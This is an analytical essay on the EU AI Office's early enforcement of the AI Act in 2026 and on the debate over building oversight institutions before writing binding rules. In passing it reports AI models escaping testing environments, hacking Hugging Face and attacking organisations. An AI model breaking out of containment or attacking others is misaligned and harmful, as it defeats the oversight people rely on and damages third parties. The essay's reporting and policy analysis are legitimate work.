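The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports these figures from a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July, Stan (2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The two counts may cover slightly different groups. By either count, the people who understand frontier models are less than a third of the office's staff, and there are less than half as many of them as there are staff at the UK institute.

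Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times as many people as the safety unit has. The true gap is probably smaller, because supervision also requires lawyers and policy staff who work elsewhere in the office.

The omnibus says the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but makes this subject to the normal budget process. This is close to the American distinction between authorising money and providing it. The preamble adds that the office needs enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which suggests legislators were worried about turnover. EU staff rules set pay grades across the Commission, so the office will probably struggle to match developers' salaries.

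The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but fines go into the general EU budget. It therefore has no steady income from the industry, such as the fees New York plans to charge.

Outside help makes up for some of the shortage. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a confidential tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. Both can bring in information that a small staff would not find alone, although someone still has to assess it.

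### The first requests

On 24 August, about three weeks after its powers began, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the supervision before these requests as very cooperative, though he saw it from the side of developers, whom his firm represents.

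The document's title was "Simple request for information". Under the omnibus rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must be correct. Only a request made by formal decision obliges it to reply. If the office used the term in the same sense here, the document did not oblige anyone to reply, even though it was the office's first use of its binding powers. However, Virkkunen had told Parliament that requests to model developers would become mandatory in August.

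Some developers did not receive requests because the Commission had already held close discussions with them, Virkkunen explained, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Skipping those developers is a sensible way to use a small staff, but the Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether it left anyone out for a worse reason.

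By then the office had a difficult case to consider. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, and Anthropic reported that one of its models had attacked three organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. Developers' duties had been in force for nearly a year, so this was a poor result for a system meant to give the office early warning.

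On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

The office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the office used its requests to ask leading developers, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

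In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the act cover an escaped model?

The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that view, the company's offence would be preparing poorly rather than running the test. The argument is stronger if the model, or a closely related one, was already on sale in Europe, because its developer then had duties there. The Commission has declined to discuss which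 versions were available in the EU.

OpenAI could also object that the Hugging Face breach happened before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission might answer that the duties already applied, or base its case on what the company did after 2 August.

California's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face hack either. The European act is much broader and has far larger penalties, but it also focuses more on models on the market than on those still inside a laboratory. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, so the gap affects at least three leading developers. The Commission can't close it by delegated act.

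### Too few experts or too much pressure?

In four months of enforcement, the AI Office has requested information but has made no known evaluation, order or fine. A shortage of experts could explain the lack of evaluations. If a thorough evaluation took six specialists three months, half of the evaluation unit's 36 people could complete 12 a year by working on nothing else. The leading developers may release more models than that.

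The shortage explains the lack of formal cases less well, because opening a case about whether OpenAI assessed its risks properly mainly requires lawyers and the company's own documents. Political pressure could more easily delay the decision to open a case, because senior officials have to weigh Washington's reaction. The interruption of the UK institute's early access in September showed that the US government was willing to interfere with foreign testing.

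There is little direct evidence that such pressure has worked on the Commission. Its spokesman publicly threatened a recall, and its first reported targets are two of the most prominent American developers. Officials who wanted to avoid a dispute would probably have started with a smaller company. A delay until January would be weak evidence of it, since a regulator should think carefully before bringing its first case on a disputed reading of the law.

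Caution and lack of time may be enough to explain this. The procedural rules for fines are only four months old, and the Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. These discussions may get problems fixed faster than litigation would, but they leave little public evidence of whether developers changed anything.

The office received its powers on time, but it is too early to know whether it will use them well. Neither Britain's promised law nor the US reporting rule took effect. In Europe, opponents of the model rules would have had to pass an amendment to stop them, and when the EU amended the act, it did not change the dates for those rules. A decision on OpenAI and Anthropic should reveal more about the office, especially if it has to publish its reasons for finding that they broke the law or for taking no action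 against them.

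## The argument over building institutions first or rules first

People who take the risks of AI seriously disagree about whether governments should build institutions or write rules first. The European Union wrote binding rules for general-purpose models and is still hiring people to enforce them, while Britain and the United States hired testers first and have yet to write such rules. The fullest argument for starting with institutions is *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI. They want governments to avoid strict regulation for now and to spend heavily on being able to regulate well later.

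### Four premises

The essay asks readers to accept four premises:

1. There is a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
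4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

If all four are true, a government that waits for proof of danger will start hiring too late, while one that writes detailed rules now will probably get them wrong. Winter and Bullock want governments to start with incident reporting, whistleblower protection, government testing and better ways to hire experts. In the United States, they want Congress to write the US centre into law and give it more money and a wider task. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes their call to spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital". Winter and Bullock accept that much of the money might be wasted, because even a small improvement in how society handles such a change would be worth far more.

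If the stakes justify almost any cost to taxpayers, they might also justify some cost to AI companies. Winter and Bullock answer that slower innovation has serious downsides of its own, since powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war.

They don't defend the first premise, and supporters of a pause accept it anyway. But it is hard to reconcile with the fourth. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance of AI starting to improve itself within 12 to 24 months. If they are right, an office that needs five years to mature will be too late. A reader of Import AI similarly doubted that governments working at their normal speed could keep up.

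To support the second premise, Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also cite the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have updated the threshold fairly quickly, whereas the legislature would have needed to pass a new bill.

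These examples are persuasive against fixed thresholds and detailed technical rules, but less so against a general power to stop a dangerous release, which requires less prediction. Uncertainty can also be a reason for caution, because a legislature can repeal a ban but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Winter and Bullock reply that regulation, too, is harder to undo than people expect. So the two sides disagree partly about whether a bad law or the release of a dangerous model would be harder to reverse.

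The events of June 2026 support the third premise. An administration that had promised light regulation restricted two of Anthropic's models within weeks of becoming alarmed about them. The fourth premise is also broadly right, although a new office can do useful work before it is fully staffed. The UK institute, for example, published its joint evaluation with the US centre about a year after it opened.

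### Laws that pass in bursts

Watney also draws on "punctuated equilibrium", the idea from political science that policy barely changes for years and then changes a great deal at once. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States created NASA, the military research agency DARPA and a large education programme within a year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act and created the Department of Homeland Security. Watney wants experts, draft laws and working relationships in place before the next sudden change. Otherwise, he expects legislators to panic or to adopt whatever is available, including rules written by industry.

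Watney's examples are good evidence that laws pass in bursts, but weaker evidence that preparation improves them. He takes no position on whether the security laws of 2001 were good. NASA is the most useful case, though it is not a regulator, because Congress could respond quickly by building it around an existing office. That office was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a research body founded in 1915, which supplied NASA's laboratories and most of its first staff.

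Events in 2026 were a partial test. Watney's list of possible triggers includes a major cyberattack and convincing evidence of misbehaviour by models inside a company. OpenAI's models then broke out of testing and hacked Hugging Face. By September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December.

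The new Congress that meets in January may be more willing to legislate, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any strict bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Public alarm therefore doesn't guarantee a chance to legislate. Any chance may be brief, which strengthens the case for having drafts ready. An office may also have to stay competent through a long wait for that chance.

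### The case against waiting

On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for mandatory safety standards set by the government, not the companies, compulsory independent audits, and for strong state laws to stay in force. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, signed as an individual. The letter doesn't mention a pause or a treaty. It describes its demands as a minimum, and groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies agreed on them.

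Supporters of a pause, a treaty or licensing have reason to fear that preparation will use up the time and political will that a binding rule needs. A legislator who has voted to fund a testing office can tell voters that he has dealt with AI, while companies get more years without restrictions. Winter and Bullock cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for a larger testing centre as a sign of wide agreement, but a critic could take it as a sign that the proposal places little burden on those companies.

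Hashim made a related complaint about the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. He feared it could use up an unusually good opportunity for legislation and prevent stronger rules later. His complaint was about a weak statute, so it applies at least as much to a modest rule as to a testing office.

Winter and Bullock oppose strict rules because they doubt that restricting research in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely in the long run, since authoritarian states would continue the work. In April 2026 they also saw no realistic chance that the United States or Europe would soon adopt a treaty against frontier development or a moratorium on data centres. They therefore argue that supporters of those measures could back capacity-building while campaigning for more. Bullock (2026) repeats the point in the newsletter AI Frontiers, saying that even people who think the plan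 is too weak should prefer it to the status quo.

That argument from realism was stronger in April than in December. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and the MONITOR Act would now require federal approval before an advanced model's release. Neither has passed, so Winter and Bullock have not been proved wrong. But over those eight months politicians became willing to sponsor a much wider range of proposals, which suggests that a campaigner who asks only for what looks achievable today may ask for too little. Bullock himself wrote in July, in a set of endorsements that Lori Trahan's office published as *What They're Saying*, that a bill as serious as the FRONTIER Act would recently have been "a pipe dream".

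A larger gap is that the essay gives no test for when to stop preparing. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation will no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. The September letter argues that the most advanced systems already pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Without an agreed test, people who would rather wait can always say it is too early.

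The essay mentions a device that could help, an "if-then" rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. For example, Congress could pass a law now requiring strict security for any model that government testers find can break into a power company's network without help. Legislators would settle the policy in advance, and the testers would decide when a model met the condition. Such a law would need both a binding rule and a competent office from the start.

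### Fear of regulators and fear of presidents

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, is a leading defender of "permissionless innovation", the idea that companies should be able to build new technology without first asking the government. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he urged Congress to stop what he called the Europeanization of American technology policy. In earlier testimony, *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* (2025), he complained that politicians had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in under five months. He objected to rules rather than to offices that test AI, and he wanted Congress to write a national framework.

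Winter and Bullock raise a libertarian objection to building capacity at all, which is that regulators who have the tools to intervene may start to imagine problems that require them. They concede that they can't rule this out, but they say that testing, hiring and gathering information give officials little power to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the rest. Bullock adds that companies might also benefit, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, a government with expertise could respond with a narrow rule instead of the broad one it might otherwise choose.

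Some libertarians agree. In its review of the draft Great American AI Act, the Cato Institute welcomed a larger US centre, hoping that in-house experts would lead to more careful regulation. It called building state capacity a priority and worried that the centre's legal basis would lapse after three years. The James Madison Institute prefers the centre's voluntary tests to any power of approval, and argues that the government can reach its goals without compulsion. The institute is using the existence of a testing office to argue against a binding rule, which is what supporters of rules fear.

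Other critics worry less about regulators who go too far than about presidents who punish their opponents. After the export controls on Anthropic in June, Thierer warned about the treatment of "politically unfavored actors" in a comment reproduced in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten protected speech. Winter and Bullock share enough of this concern to leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. Import AI supports all of their recommendations but doubts that the proposed powers are as safe as they suggest, since a determined government can use an authority in ways well beyond what its drafters imagined.

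In June, however, the government used an old export law against Anthropic, so keeping the testing centre small and weak did not protect the company. In his commentary on the draft Great American AI Act, Bullock expects the executive branch and the security agencies to keep handling dangerous models case by case, on doubtful legal grounds, unless Congress writes a proper framework. A statute with published criteria would limit officials as well as developers.

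Winter and Bullock propose supervision by Congress and the White House as a safeguard. This may restrain an overzealous regulator, but it is little help if the White House itself misuses the regulator's power. Making the regulator independent may not be possible. A reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026, under which the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

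Asterisk proposes spreading expertise and authority more widely. It supports a bipartisan bill that would let AI whistleblowers who suffered retaliation go to federal court if the Labor Department failed to decide their case within 180 days. Asterisk also proposes giving Congress and state attorneys general technical experts. The article acknowledges that this arrangement could slow down a future administration with good policies. That would be a serious drawback if a dangerous model required action within days, but the arrangement would make it harder for one hostile official to disable the whole system.

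### An example with invented numbers

Another objection is that companies and politicians can ignore an office that only advises. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, notes that developers can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time. It proposes making vetting mandatory and barring the public release of models that fail. The US centre's tests apparently had little influence on the June decision about Anthropic's models.

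The strength of this objection to building institutions first depends on how often anyone uses the office's advice. Suppose Congress has a 0.6 chance of getting an opening to pass a strong AI law in the next several years. Suppose also that the office has a 0.7 chance of still being competent when the opening comes, and that legislators then have a 0.5 chance of using its advice. If that advice would improve the law by 100, in arbitrary units, the office's expected value is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 21.

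Suppose campaigners could instead spend their effort on a modest binding rule that would pass this year. The office is the better choice if the rule is worth 15, but the rule is better if it is worth 30. Changing only the chance that legislators use the advice gives the following results.

| Chance the advice is used | Value of the office | Compared with a rule worth 15 | Compared with a rule worth 30 |
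|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.4 | Rule is better | Rule is better |
| 0.5 | 21 | Office is better | Rule is better |
| 0.8 | 33.6 | Office is better | Office is better |

The office is as good as the weaker rule when the chance that politicians listen to experts is about 0.36, and as good as the stronger one when that chance is about 0.71. Someone who expects politicians to ignore experts should therefore prefer almost any useful rule now, while someone who expects them to listen can reasonably wait for a better one.

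The June episode is an imperfect guide to this chance because it concerned a decision by the president's advisers about two products, whereas the example concerns Congress drafting a law. Legislators have sometimes relied heavily on officials' experience, as they did with the 1938 drug act. Therefore, 0.5 is plausible for legislation even if 0.2 would be more realistic for White House decisions.

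The 0.7 chance of competence looks optimistic. At a 5% yearly risk of abolition, about 77% of offices would last five years, so reaching 0.7 would require about nine in ten of those to remain competent. In 2026 alone, the US centre had three different heads and lost its freedom to publish about American models.

The gain of 100 is also easy to exaggerate, because it should include only what the office adds to the law Congress would have passed without it. If legislators and outside experts could have achieved 60 of the 100 by themselves, the office would add 40 and its value would fall from 21 to 8.4. But the example ignores the work an office does while it waits, such as finding weaknesses that developers then fix.

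### What campaigners said about the 2026 bills

Campaign groups' reactions to the bills of 2026 suggest that they rarely object to new institutions themselves. The draft Great American AI Act, published in June, would strengthen the US centre and override state laws on AI development for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, the home state of the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify the override.

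The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, had a narrower override and stronger auditing. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, called it "meaningfully better" than the draft. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute considered it the strongest federal proposal so far, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, liked the audits partly because they would "build capacity" quickly. Lori Trahan's office selected these comments to promote the bill, so they leave out its harshest critics, but they still show that several safety groups were willing to support a modest law that created a new federal office.

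Supporting that law did not stop them from asking for more. Two months later Encode signed the September letter, which demanded binding standards set by the government. Even the revised FRONTIER Act lacks such standards. This is some evidence against the fear that campaigners will stop pushing after a modest measure. It is weaker evidence about legislators, who may lose interest sooner.

The bill to ban superintelligence drew the sharpest criticism from the other direction. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes it as a plan for comprehensive government control of AI and advanced computing. The ban would also need institutions, because somebody would have to decide which systems counted as superintelligent and check that nobody was building one.

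### When the two aims compete

Both sides want some institutions and some rules. Winter and Bullock's own plan includes binding duties to report incidents, publish safety policies and, later, submit to audits. They think these duties are light, and estimate that the lapsed federal reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The groups that want strict standards also want someone competent to enforce them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the government should already have the power to set safety standards and stop a model, or should wait for clearer evidence.

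A rule can also help build an office. It can bring in money through fees and information through compulsory reports, and it can give skilled people a reason to stay, since someone would have to act on their findings. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that Congress create a new expert agency as part of a wider reform of technology law. It compares today's reliance on old statutes to the shortcuts programmers take under pressure, which make every later change harder. On this view, a weak first measure can make a stronger one harder to pass or enforce if Congress has to build around its defects.

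Writing rules first carries a different risk, that regulators will lack the experts to enforce them. The podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discussed this danger in Europe, and the small size of the European AI Office's evaluation team makes it a reasonable worry. But the AI Act also gave that team the right to examine models, which the better-staffed British institute still lacks.

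In the invented example, suppose that the rule worth 15 also gives the office fees and reports, which raise its chance of staying competent to 0.8 and its chance of being heeded to 0.6. The office is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 100 = 28.8, and the package is worth 43.8. Even if the rule made Congress less likely to act again, the package would be worth less than the office alone only if the chance of a later opening fell from 0.6 to below 0.13.

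The package could still be worth less than the office alone if it gave up too much. If it also cancelled state laws worth 25, its value would drop to 18.8, slightly below the office's 21. Bullock objected to the draft Great American AI Act on similar grounds. He expected the states to pass stronger laws between 2027 and 2029 that the draft would have blocked. Because Congress legislates so rarely, he feared that a good framework for 2026 would stay in place long after it became inadequate.

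The aims also compete when an office gets information by promising that regulators won't use it against the company, as the centre would under the House bill to codify it. They compete for votes in Congress too, and that is harder to avoid. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Advocates who can get only one AI bill to a vote may have to choose between insisting on binding standards and accepting a law that only establishes the office. The second is easier to pass, as the House committee's unanimous vote to codify the centre showed, but they would then need another vote for the rules.
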